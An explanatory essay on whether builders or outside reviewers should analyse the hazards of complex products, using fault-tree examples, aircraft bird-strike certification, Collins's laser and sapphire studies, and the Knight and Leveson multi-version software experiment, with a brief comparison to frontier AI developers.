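# Tacit design knowledge and the case for manufacturer-run safety analysis

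## How hazards in complex products are analysed, and who does the work

Tacit design knowledge is what the designers of a product know from doing the work and have not written down, or cannot fully write down. It matters in safety regulation because engineers and regulators in several industries have argued that only the builder of an airliner, a reactor or a medicine (the organisation that designs and makes it) understands the product well enough to find the ways it could hurt people, and that the builder should therefore do the safety analysis. Opponents want people outside the company to do at least part of the analysis, since engineers can overlook faults in their own work and their employer loses money when they find one. Others take a middle position, that outsiders should judge whether the builder's engineers are competent and honest, and leave the analysis of the product to them.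 The dispute now extends to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability.

### Tacit knowledge, know-how and know-why

An experienced baker, for example, can feel when dough has been kneaded enough, but if she tries to describe the feeling in a recipe she may get no further than "smooth and elastic", which is of little use to someone who has never felt it. Before the Japanese firm Matsushita released its home bread machine in 1986, the software developer Ikuko Tanaka trained with the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel to learn how to knead. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote about this sort of knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension*. According to the article *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, his starting point was that "we can know more than we can tell".

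Some of an engineering firm's tacit knowledge is unwritten only because nobody had time to record it, such as why a bracket is two millimetres thicker than the calculation required, or which supplier's seals gave trouble on an earlier model. An outsider can learn this by asking, provided that the person who knows still works there and is willing to answer. Other tacit knowledge cannot be written down, and an outsider can get it only by working alongside the people who have it, as Tanaka did. Much of the disagreement about safety analysis is over how much of a builder's knowledge is of this second kind.

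Know-how is also distinct from know-why, and a person can have either without the other. The baker has know-how because she can make good bread, even if she has never heard of gluten. A cereal chemist who can explain that kneading links the proteins in flour into a stretchy network that traps gas has know-why, but may bake badly. Engineers, too, inherit procedures that experience has shown to work but that no one in the firm can explain. This hardly matters for ordinary production, but it matters for safety, because know-how is most reliable under the conditions in which people acquired it, and accidents often happen outside those conditions. To predict what a part will do at a temperature nobody has tried, an engineer needs some idea of why it behaves as it does.

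Philosophers have a related debate, which began in 1949 when Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of a learner whose instructor points at a swimmer and says, truthfully, that this is a way the learner could swim too. The learner now knows a fact about how to swim but may still be unable to do it. Ryle's opponents, the "intellectualists", maintain that know-how is knowledge of facts, but many of them add that the person must grasp the facts in a specially practical way, which watching and listening do not supply. Both views have much the same implication for a safety regulator, who may read a complete and accurate file on a product and still be unable to do what the designers can do.

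### Two methods of hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a product can cause harm, with an estimate of how likely and how severe each is. Two common methods are failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from the failure of a single part and works forward to the consequences, and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back to the causes. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recommends using both kinds of reasoning, since working backward keeps the analyst's attention on the accident that matters and working forward helps ensure the search is broad enough.

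In an invented example, the boiler of an office coffee machine consists of a sealed metal vessel with a heater inside, a thermostat that switches the heater off when the water is hot enough, and a relief valve that releases steam if the pressure gets too high. For an FMEA, the analyst lists the parts and the ways each can fail (its failure modes), then traces the effect of each failure on the whole machine. The example uses four severity grades from NASA, ranging from negligible to catastrophic.

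| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the machine | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Sticks on | Water overheats; relief valve opens and vents steam | Marginal |
| Thermostat | Sticks off | Water stays cold | Critical |
| Relief valve | Jams shut | None that anyone notices | Negligible |
| Relief valve | Leaks | Pressure is low and the coffee is poor | Marginal |
| Vessel wall | Cracks | Boiler bursts and scalds whoever is near | Catastrophic |

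A fuller version would also give each part's failure rate and the share of its failures that occur in each mode. The jammed relief valve would still look harmless, because it is dangerous only if the thermostat also sticks on, and an FMEA considers faults one at a time. NASA states this limit of the method plainly. Analysts can extend an FMEA to pairs of faults by checking every failure against every other in a grid, but the grid soon grows too large for products with many parts.

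The fault tree catches the combination. Its starting point, the "top event", is the burst boiler, and the analyst asks what could bring that about. Either the wall gives way at normal pressure, or the pressure rises too high. The pressure rises too high only if the thermostat sticks on and the relief valve jams shut. Written as logic:

burst = wall cracks OR (thermostat sticks on AND valve jams shut)

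The "minimal cut sets" are the smallest sets of faults that are enough to cause the accident. Here they are the cracked wall alone, and the thermostat together with the valve. A set with only one member deserves attention first, because that fault can cause the accident by itself.

Analysts can then add probabilities to the tree. Suppose that in a given year the thermostat sticks on in 1 machine in 100, the valve jams shut in 1 in 100, and the wall cracks in 1 in 100,000. If the first two faults are independent, both occur in 1 machine in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100). Adding the cracked wall gives 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00011, or one burst a year for about every 9,000 machines.

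But suppose limescale from hard water coats the thermostat's sensor, making it read low, and also cements the valve shut. If both happen in 1 machine in 500 each year, they add 0.002 to the total. The estimate rises to about 0.0021, or one burst a year for roughly every 470 machines, which is about nineteen times the earlier figure. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and it is the classic way a backup becomes useless. NASA gives the example of identical valves that a single manufacturing defect can disable together.

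The arithmetic was correct both times, and the answer changed because of a fact about limescale. A designer might know that the sensor sits in the corner of the vessel where scale collects. A repairer who has opened three hundred of these machines might know that too, and might also know that offices never descale them, which the designer may not.

A fault tree therefore covers only the faults that its analysts think of and, according to NASA, judge realistic. The handbook also warns that a team using FMEA or similar methods can mistake form for substance and end up filling in columns instead of analysing anything. It calls it foolhardy to expect one analyst to survey every fault in a system of any complexity. A probabilistic risk assessment follows whole chains of events from a first mishap to a final outcome, using fault trees to estimate the chance that each system along the way fails.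 For the Space Shuttle, such an assessment could include tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of trees. Often only 10 to 20 per cent of the basic faults contribute much to the total chance of failure, so a reviewer with a small staff can check those first, though this won't reveal a fault that nobody put in the tree.

The techniques are open to anyone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, published the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981). The handbook drew on a course that had run since 1975 for more than 200 of the commission's staff and contractors. An outsider can learn to draw a fault tree in a classroom, but knowing what to put in it is harder.

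NASA gives an example in which this makes a large difference. Two amplifiers run side by side, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If any failure of either one brought the system down, the chance of losing the system would be at most 2 in 1,000. But experience with such amplifiers suggests that 90 per cent of failures leave the second amplifier able to carry on. Counting only the other 10 per cent, the chance of losing the system to a single fault falls to 2 in 10,000. This tenfold reduction depends entirely on the 90 per cent figure, which comes from people who have seen such amplifiers fail. An analyst without that experience would have to use the higher estimate or rely on someone else's judgment for the lower one.

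Tests need the same sort of judgement. To win approval, a new jet engine has to survive sucking in birds, which testers fire from a cannon into the engine as it runs at high speed. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, a study of how the United States certifies aircraft, used this test to show how much interpretation an apparently simple rule can require. The birds must hit the engine where it is most vulnerable, so somebody has to decide where that is. On most modern engines it is the leading edge of the fan blade, but a heavier or faster bird can shift the worst stress elsewhere, for example to the blade's root. The test speed is 200 knots. Critics wanted 250, the legal limit at low altitude. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, answered that a faster bird would make the test easier, because at about 200 knots the blade takes its biggest slice of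 bird at the worst angle. The Airline Pilots Association doubted that anyone had proved this, and pointed out that airliners were flying faster at low altitude than they used to. Judging the FAA's claim takes close knowledge of how a particular blade bends and breaks, but the point about flying speeds came from people who fly the aircraft and had no part in designing them.

### Who designs, tests, analyses and approves

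Who does this work varies by industry. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine American systems of safety and financial auditing and splits each audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Different people can take each step, so more than one party usually does the safety analysis.

Airliner certification is the most detailed example of this pattern. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the agency first sets the rules the design must meet. For each rule, the builder then proposes the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations it will use to show compliance, and the FAA decides whether these are technically sound. The builder supplies the engineering data and safety assessments and runs extensive ground and flight tests. FAA staff inspect the prototypes, check compliance and oversee the flight tests,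 and the agency then approves the design by issuing a type certificate. The federal rule on flight tests, reprinted in *Regulatory Compliance Training* (2025), a course from the repair-station trade association ARSA, requires the builder, as applicant, to make the tests itself. Before they start, the FAA must already have a flight test report, which for a large airliner must be signed by the builder's test pilot. The FAA estimates that the whole process takes five to nine years for a new type.

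For American practice, the four products compare as follows.

| Product | Designs | Tests | Analyses the hazards | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, with FAA inspection and oversight | Manufacturer; the FAA or its designees check compliance | FAA |
| Nuclear reactor | Vendor | Vendor, often on components and scaled-down rigs | Vendor writes the safety analysis; NRC staff review it and can run calculations of their own | NRC |
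| Medicine | Drug company (the "sponsor") | Sponsor organises the trials; doctors run them on patients | Sponsor analyses the results; the agency's reviewers examine them and can rework the data | Food and Drug Administration |
| Frontier AI model | Developer | Developer, plus outside evaluators to whom it gives access | Developer, with some outside assessments | No agency; the developer decides on release |

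In the first three rows, the builder does most of the testing and writes the first analysis, and a public agency makes the final decision. The builder also carries the responsibility. *The FAA and Industry Guide to Product Certification*, from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), puts full legal and regulatory responsibility for compliance on the applicant. In the AI row, no public agency makes the final decision, although some jurisdictions have begun to place legal duties on developers.

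The table shows the formal division of labour, which can differ from practice. Stein and colleagues class aviation among the industries in which public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps of an audit. But Downer argues that the FAA hands most of the technical assessment back to designees, manufacturer employees authorised to make findings on the agency's behalf. A certificate signed by an official may therefore rest on the manufacturer's knowledge.

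Nobody disputes that designing the product takes the builder's knowledge. People disagree about which of the remaining tasks also need that knowledge, and which tasks would be done better by people without it. The remaining tasks are listing the ways the parts can fail, estimating how often each failure will occur, choosing the tests, interpreting the results, and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

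## The argument that only builders know enough

Some engineers and regulators would leave nearly all of these tasks to the builder. In its strongest form, their argument runs as follows:

1. The hazards of a complex product hide in small details and in the ways its parts act on one another.
2. Judging whether a detail or an interaction is dangerous takes experience of designing and testing that product, or one very like it.
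3. Engineers cannot write much of that experience down.
4. Outsiders cannot acquire it in time to be of use, or at a cost anyone would bear.
5. Builders want their products to be safe.
6. So builders should run the safety analysis.

Much of the evidence comes from sociologists who were studying how laboratories and engineers work, most of whom were not writing about safety regulation.

### Details, and the experience to judge them

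On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a warehouse near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot missile battery defending the area did not fire because its radar system had failed to track the Scud. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, traces the failure to an error of 0.0001 per cent in how one part of the software represented time. Someone reading a general description of the Patriot would have had little chance of finding that error.

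MacKenzie adds two other causes: mistaken assumptions about how soldiers would operate the system, and slow delivery of the corrected software, which arrived a day late. In the cases he collected of accidental death involving computers, a technical design flaw was rarely the only cause. More of the deaths seemed to result from technical faults combined with the way people worked, though he had detailed investigations of only a few. His cases support the claim that hazards can be hard to see in details and interactions. They are weaker support for leaving the analysis with the builder, who knows the software but may know less than the soldiers do about how soldiers use it.

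The bird test for jet engines shows more clearly why experience of the design matters. According to Cabinet magazine (2009), an engine must take in one four-pound bird (eight pounds for very large engines), then a volley of eight 1.5-pound birds, then sixteen three-ounce birds. The engine fails if it catches fire, if the operator cannot shut it down afterwards, or if blade fragments tear through the casing. Engines are expensive to destroy, so the FAA wants each test to reproduce the worst damage a bird could do.

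The FAA calls an engine's weak point its critical impact parameter, meaning the stress, bending or twisting at a particular place that is most likely to make the engine fail. Besides stress on the front edge or root of the fan blade, the FAA guidance that Downer quotes lists other candidates. Some blades have small braces partway along that press against the braces of their neighbours. A bird can bend these blades until the braces ride over one another, so that the engine loses thrust or a blade breaks. A wide blade without braces may survive at the front but be damaged at the back as the shock travels across it. It may also twist in the slot that holds it and strike the next blade. If an engineer picks the wrong weak point, the engine may pass the test but fail when a bird hits it in service.

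The choice of test speed is just as awkward. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how the FAA could be right that a bird at 250 knots would stress the blade less than one at 200. Each passing blade cuts a slice off the bird. The faster the bird, the further it travels before the next blade arrives, so the thickness of the slice grows in proportion to the speed. But the blades sit at an angle, and a faster bird moves more nearly along the surface of the blade and gives it a more glancing blow. Suppose that a bird at 400 knots would slide past without pushing the blade sideways at all. The sideways push is then proportional to:

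speed × (400 − speed)

At 200 knots this gives 200 × 200 = 40,000. At 250 knots it gives 250 × 150 = 37,500, about 6 per cent less, and 200 knots is the worst possible speed for this blade. If the blade is angled so that the bird would have to reach 600 knots to slide past, the figures become 200 × 400 = 80,000 and 250 × 350 = 87,500. The faster bird then pushes about 9 per cent harder, and the critics who wanted 250 knots are right. Real blades also twist along their length and bend when struck, so this calculation alone can't show which speed is worse for an actual engine.

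The pilots' association didn't need to understand blade design to ask for proof of the FAA's claim. Proving it is hard even for specialists, who according to Downer disagree about how the blades fracture. But the engine maker doesn't have all the relevant expertise. Ornithologists and statisticians also contribute to the test, and the FAA, which builds no engines, defended the 200-knot figure.

### Laboratories that could not copy a laser from the page

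Reviewers cannot learn everything engineers know from documents if engineers cannot write it all down. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gave a reason to doubt that they can: he knew how to ride a bicycle and how to swim, but he could not tell anyone how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. The aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti applied a similar idea to design in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), which includes practical considerations that designers learn mostly on the job among the kinds of knowledge they use.

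The sociologist Harry Collins went to physics laboratories to see whether advanced technology resembles cycling in this respect. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) follows the spread of a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. By the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to, and Collins interviewed their scientists, and later those at the North American laboratories they had learned from. The laser was not especially difficult to build, since someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Several articles about it were in print, yet nobody Collins spoke to had got one working from written sources alone. The successful laboratories had all visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with them. Two of the scientists he interviewed had tried to learn from someone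 who had "all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

In an interview for Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave an example of what the written sources left out. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor, and a physicist working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench. The wire to the top electrode is then too long, and its inductance (its tendency to resist sudden changes in current) stops the laser from working. A physicist who had seen a working laser would have known to build a metal frame that held the capacitor raised near the electrode.

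The laboratories that passed on the knowledge did not fully understand their own machines. One scientist involved in developing the laser told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Another laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British group found this impossible, but another filed the shapes roughly by hand and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that perhaps six months and £2,000 were lost because this information was not shared. The scientists could make a laser run but did not understand it well enough to say which of its features mattered. Hazard analysts need to know this, which weakens the case for relying on builders alone.

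Collins admitted that he had picked a field that suited his thesis. It was new, so few scientists had learned its techniques as students, and it was experimental, so he could see the results of what they knew. The scientists he studied were also competing, and some answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so some of what looked like tacit knowledge was secrecy.

### Weapons designers, and skill that dies out

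Nuclear weapons are a harder test, since governments have had strong reasons to copy them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the skill of designing them could die out if designers stopped work and trained no successors. Later engineers would then have to reinvent the weapons to some extent, even if they had the old drawings. The version in MacKenzie's book draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories.

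The history of the first bomb gives the argument some support. MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff. In June 1945 one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, gave a courier for Soviet intelligence a description of the bomb with a detailed diagram. The Soviet and British programmes both began by trying to reproduce the American design, but MacKenzie and Spinardi found that both were closer to reinvention than to copying.

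They called their evidence strong but not conclusive, and it also shows that determined outsiders can succeed. By the mid-1990s five countries besides the United States had set off nuclear explosions. Builders can also lose the skill. Linton Brooks, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, said in Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* that everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to service would fit in one bus. Most could have retired the next day. A company whose experienced engineers have left may know little more about an old product than a careful reader of its files.

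Both studies concern people who were trying to make something, whereas a safety reviewer only has to judge it. A reviewer who could never get the laser to work might still notice that it was likely to electrocute someone. There is less evidence about outsiders who only had to judge a design. At the end of the Cold War, scientists at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, reviewed the Los Alamos design for the W88 warhead, concluded that it was unsafe and advised against building it. According to Washington Monthly, they were wrong. If so, even professional warhead designers could misjudge someone else's design, as the builders' argument would predict. But the two laboratories were competitors, so rivalry may explain the mistake better than missing knowledge does. The mistake was also a false alarm, which is usually less dangerous than a missed hazard.

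### Whether outsiders could catch up

Downer takes the claim about outsiders furthest. He thinks the FAA would be badly placed to judge new aircraft even with infinite resources, because its staff lack what he calls technological intimacy, the close familiarity that comes from working on a design. An engineer told him that only peers, and no third party, could tell which of the engineer's colleagues understood computerised flight controls or damage-tolerant composite structures and which merely talked well. Downer also cites Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in high-risk industries. Perrow observed in 1984 that organisations producing dangerous technologies commonly help to regulate themselves, because nobody else has enough technical knowledge.

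The claim about infinite resources is hard to reconcile with the history of the laser or the bomb, in which outsiders caught up once they had enough contact or money. A more modest version is that outsiders could learn enough, but no government would pay for it, so regulators look for something cheaper, such as judging the builder's engineers. A former aviation engineer asked Downer to imagine the government creating a certifying organisation parallel to the existing makers of airframes and engines, and plainly thought the idea absurd. It would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the manufacturers, and give its recruits real design work so that their experience didn't go out of date.

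### The builder's interest in safety

Even if outsiders know too little to do the analysis, a builder might do it badly or hide the results. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that builders want safe products, which Downer calls the aligned-interests argument. A National Academy of Sciences committee relied on it in 1980, reassured by the manufacturer's fear of lost sales and litigation, and government auditors took a similar view in 2004. Engineers have personal reasons too. One told Downer that everyone on an airliner project knows that their own wives, mothers and children will fly on the plane.

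The DC-10 shows how badly a reputation for being unsafe can hurt a manufacturer. After a run of well-publicised accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, the airline TWA took out full-page advertisements to say that it owned no DC-10s, and carriers around the world cancelled their options to buy the aircraft. Few bought its successor, the MD-11, though it was well regarded, and the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. But Downer describes the DC-10's bad reputation as statistically questionable. Buyers were reacting to headlines, and only after people had died. The threat of lost sales therefore gives a builder good reason to fear a crash but doesn't help it much in finding the fault that might cause one.

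Other pressures work against caution. A company may stake its survival on a new aircraft, and failing certification can be enormously expensive. Downer doubts that the company's tolerance for risk could be unaffected by this. He also points out that if self-interest were enough to ensure safety, the FAA would have little need to certify anything.

The argument is also stronger in aviation than in most industries. Perrow thought aircraft makers and airlines were "uniquely favored" to support safety because their profits depend on it and because the victims of a crash are known right away and can include members of Congress. Shipping companies, by contrast, have comprehensive insurance that protects them from the cost of disasters at sea. When harm appears years later or is hard to trace to one product, a builder may lose little by selling a dangerous product, even if it sincerely wants its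 products to be safe.

Defenders of manufacturer-run analysis do not need this premise. Downer considers the conflict of interest real but the criticism "largely moot", because nearly everyone who has looked at the system agrees that there are few alternatives. The defense therefore depends mainly on the premise that outsiders cannot acquire the knowledge. If they can, regulators who doubt the builder's motives have a good reason to bring in someone else; otherwise they have to rely on the builder despite their doubts.

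### Secret, unwritten and unwritable

The strength of the premise that only builders know enough depends on why outsiders lack the knowledge, and writers call knowledge "tacit" for several reasons. Gourlay, in *'Tacit knowledge'*, found eight uses of the phrase in empirical research and argued that some of them cover things people know explicitly.

Gourlay's complaint matters for regulators because the remedy depends on why the knowledge is tacit. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, drew finer distinctions in a study of an experiment that Western physicists had failed for years to reproduce. A team at Moscow State University had reported that vibrations in a sapphire crystal die away very slowly, with a quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million. No Western laboratory had exceeded about 50 million, and some scientists doubted the Russian figure. In the summer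 of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then worked in Glasgow for a week, but the Glasgow group still could not reproduce the result. The Russian physicist returned in 1999, and after another week of joint work they measured a Q above 100 million.

The Glasgow group had lacked some knowledge that was not written down. The Russian hung his crystals on a much shorter thread than the Glasgow group did, which made the thread less likely to drain energy from the crystal. He also did his early runs in a poorer vacuum, which saved over an hour each time. The Russians could have put both facts in a letter, but they had not thought to mention them, and the Glasgow group had not known to ask.

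The thread needed a thin film of grease where it touched the crystal, and the published account even suggested pork fat. Too much made the crystal wobble and too little made the thread stick, but nobody could put the right amount into words. One of the Glasgow physicists told Collins that he could "sort of tell" from the band of grease left behind. The visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear, and the Glasgow group found that this worked only with some people's skin. They began recording in their notebooks when they switched from one colleague's grease to another's.

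An outsider can be missing knowledge for any of the reasons in the table, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Knowledge | Why outsiders lack it | Example | How they could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | The builder withholds it | Laser scientists who answered questions but volunteered nothing | Legal power to demand records and answers |
| Unwritten | The builder hasn't recorded it, or doesn't realise that it matters | The capacitor's position; the length of the crystal's thread | Time with the designers, and good questions |
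| Unwritable | Words do not convey it | The right amount of grease | Doing the work alongside someone who can |

Knowledge can permanently exclude outsiders only if it cannot be written down and they never get to do the work. The Glasgow physicists learned about the grease by standing at the same bench as the Russians, and one of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford on an American crystal with no Russian present. They were already experienced experimenters, which must have helped. Collins has a separate category for abilities that people cannot explain even to themselves, such as forming sentences in their native language. He thought no such ability had passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared a broad scientific background.

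Much of the evidence for the argument concerns knowledge that could have been written down but had not been. "Keep the capacitor close to the electrode" and "banister rail will do" are both easy to put in writing. Such knowledge also tends to get written down as a field matures. Within a few years of the laser's announcement, Collins found an unusually full set of instructions in print, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and companies were selling finished machines. Even so, an American laboratory that set out to follow the instructions first telephoned the people who wrote them to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material as a result.

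The premise about outsiders therefore holds mainly as a claim about time and cost. One group of experts needed three weeks of shared work, spread over about a year, to learn one measurement. An airliner depends on a great many such judgements, and a new design requires new ones.

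## The argument for analysis by people who did not build it

Supporters of outside analysis think many hazards are missed because the builder believes something false, and that the same belief shapes both the product and the builder's analysis of it. They can hold this view while accepting that the builder knows more about the product than anyone else. The builders' argument rests on a different explanation, that hazards are missed because of gaps in knowledge, which the people who know most are best placed to fill.

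Suppose the designer of the office coffee machine believes that offices descale their machines every few months, because the manual tells them to. She therefore gives the boiler no protection against limescale, and she leaves limescale out of the fault tree for the same reason. The tree looks complete to her, but her estimate of how often boilers burst is far too low. She could know everything about the thermostat and the valve and still make this mistake, because it comes from a false belief about how offices maintain the machine.

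Schedules and sunk costs make such mistakes harder to correct. By the time a company finishes its hazard analysis, it has usually paid for tooling and promised delivery dates, so an engineer who reports a new hazard is asking colleagues to redo their work. This pressure can affect even honest estimates. For NASA's pair of amplifiers, raising the estimated share of failures that leave the second one working from 90 to 95 per cent would halve the estimated chance of losing the system, and lowering it to 80 per cent would double it. An engineer with a deadline might sincerely settle on 95 without leaving any record of why.

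A builder is also an organisation, and what one employee knows may never reach another. A repairer may know that offices never descale their machines but write only "valve replaced" in a service log that the designers don't read. The company then has the knowledge, but the fault tree lacks it. An outsider who can read the log and question both the repairer and the designers might make the connection without knowing how to design a boiler. An outsider who sees only the finished fault tree, however, is worse placed than either the repairer or the designers to notice what is missing.

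### Degrees of independence

"Independent" can mean several things in safety regulation. The weakest sense appears in the American quality standards for nuclear power plants, Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal regulations on nuclear energy. Criterion III, on design control, requires someone other than the original designer to check the design, but the checker may work for the same organisation. The parallel rule for storing spent fuel, which FindLaw reproduces, has the same provision and allows the checkers to review the design, repeat the calculation by a different or simpler method, or run a test.

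Even a conscientious colleague may not catch a mistaken assumption under this rule. The opening of Criterion III, reprinted in an NRC inspection document, requires the company to translate the "design basis" correctly into drawings, specifications and procedures. The design basis is the set of functions and conditions that engineers design the plant for. If it omits a condition that the plant will actually meet, the drawings can follow it perfectly and still be unsafe. *10 C.F.R. Appendix B to Part 50* also requires later design changes to be approved by the organisation that did the original design, unless the applicant names another. This makes sense if the original designers are the ones who know what a change might upset, so the criterion also partly reflects the builders' argument.

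Checkers can be further removed from the designers than this.

| Who checks | Who pays | What they work from | What they still share with the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague who did not do the original design | Builder | The builder's drawings, software and data | Managers, deadlines and the firm's habits |
| A safety department under a separate manager | Builder | The same | The employer and the firm's habits |
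| An outside consultant | Builder | The builder's documents, perhaps with other software | The builder's account of the product, and an interest in being hired again |
| A regulator's reviewers | The state, or fees it collects | Mostly the builder's file | The builder's account of the product |
| A separate body with its own tools and money | The state or another funder | Its own tests and calculations as well as the file | Textbooks, training and the common beliefs of the field |

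Only the regulator's reviewers and the separate body make a fully independent check, since the others answer to the builder. But a reviewer who does not work for the builder may still think like its engineers. A government reviewer, for example, may have studied under the same professors and use the same failure data.

### What a shared assumption costs

In a hypothetical example, a product has 1,000 equally serious hazards, and its builder finds 900 of them. A second team then examines the product and overlooks one hazard in ten. If its oversights are unrelated to the builder's, it finds 90 of the 100 hazards the builder missed, leaving 10.

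Now suppose that 50 of the builder's 100 misses come from an assumption that the second team also makes. It finds none of those. It finds 45 of the other 50 and overlooks 5, so 55 remain. The second team is as skilled as before, but it leaves more than five times as many hazards behind. In general:

hazards remaining = hazards the builder missed × (s + (1 − s) × m)

Here s is the share of the builder's misses that come from a shared assumption, and m is the fraction of the remaining misses that the second team also overlooks. If s is 0.5 and m is 0.1, the formula gives 100 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 55.

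More skill helps surprisingly little, because a second team that overlooked nothing outside the shared assumption would still leave 50. A team of outsiders who know the product poorly might overlook 40 per cent of what they could have found, but share the assumption behind only a tenth of the builder's misses. They would leave 100 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 46, fewer than the skilled team's 55, and would do worse than that team only if they overlooked more than half of what they could have found. Tacit design knowledge lowers m and distance from the builder lowers s, so the two sides are partly disagreeing about whether m or s is larger in practice.

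The two teams could not discover the problem by comparing lists. Suppose the second team examines the whole product and finds 810 of the 900 hazards on the builder's list, plus the 45 new ones. Because it found 90 per cent of the builder's hazards, a statistician might infer that the 855 hazards it found are 90 per cent of the total, which would then be 950. The two lists together contain 945, so only 5 hazards would seem to remain. In fact 55 remain, because the calculation leaves out the 50 that neither team could see.

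### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers have a practical reason to ask how often separate teams make the same mistake. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions at once and accepts the majority's answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again, now that language models write programs cheaply. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in a million runs. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps.

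In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California at Irvine wrote eighteen, all from one specification. Each program had to examine radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

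Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and on two cases eight programs failed at once.

The students' separation did not prevent this. In the researchers' preliminary analysis, every fault found in more than one program appeared in programs from both universities. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Californian program failed on all of them too. Another Californian program failed on 260 cases, and no Virginia program failed on any of those. Where the students had studied did not predict whether two programs' failures would overlap completely or not at all.

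About half of all the faults appeared in two or more of the 27 programs. This is a different quantity from the half in the worked example, because two programs picked at random would usually have less in common.

The shared faults give some idea of what a common assumption looks like. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by working out the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is either 180 degrees or zero, but more than one student remembered only one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round their numbers. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for either mistake. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

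One explanation Knight and Leveson offered is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. If this explanation is right, hiring a second team from a different employer will not help much with the hard parts. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware engineers look for common cause failures and change the design to prevent them, rather than leaving variety to chance. A regulator could do something similar by choosing reviewers whose work exposes them to different facts, such as the airline pilots who questioned the speed of the bird test.

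Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their programmers were students, that the programs ran to at most about a thousand lines, and that the result might not extend to other problems. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that a system might be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts, not that extra versions were useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

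The evidence also bears only indirectly on hazard analysis. The students all solved the same problem from scratch, whereas an outside reviewer usually reads what the builder has already written. A reviewer can look for gaps in it, but may also adopt its assumptions without noticing.

### Teams that analysed the same plant

Separate analysts can also disagree so widely that a regulator cannot tell whose figure to use. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra in Italy investigated this by giving several teams the same system to analyse. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) lists four such exercises, on system reliability, common cause failures, human error and sequences of events. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes the second, in which ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater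 system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. Such a system supplies cooling water when the main supply fails, so engineers duplicate its equipment. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) records that the exercise on human error drew fifteen teams from eleven countries, from industry, electricity companies and licensing bodies.

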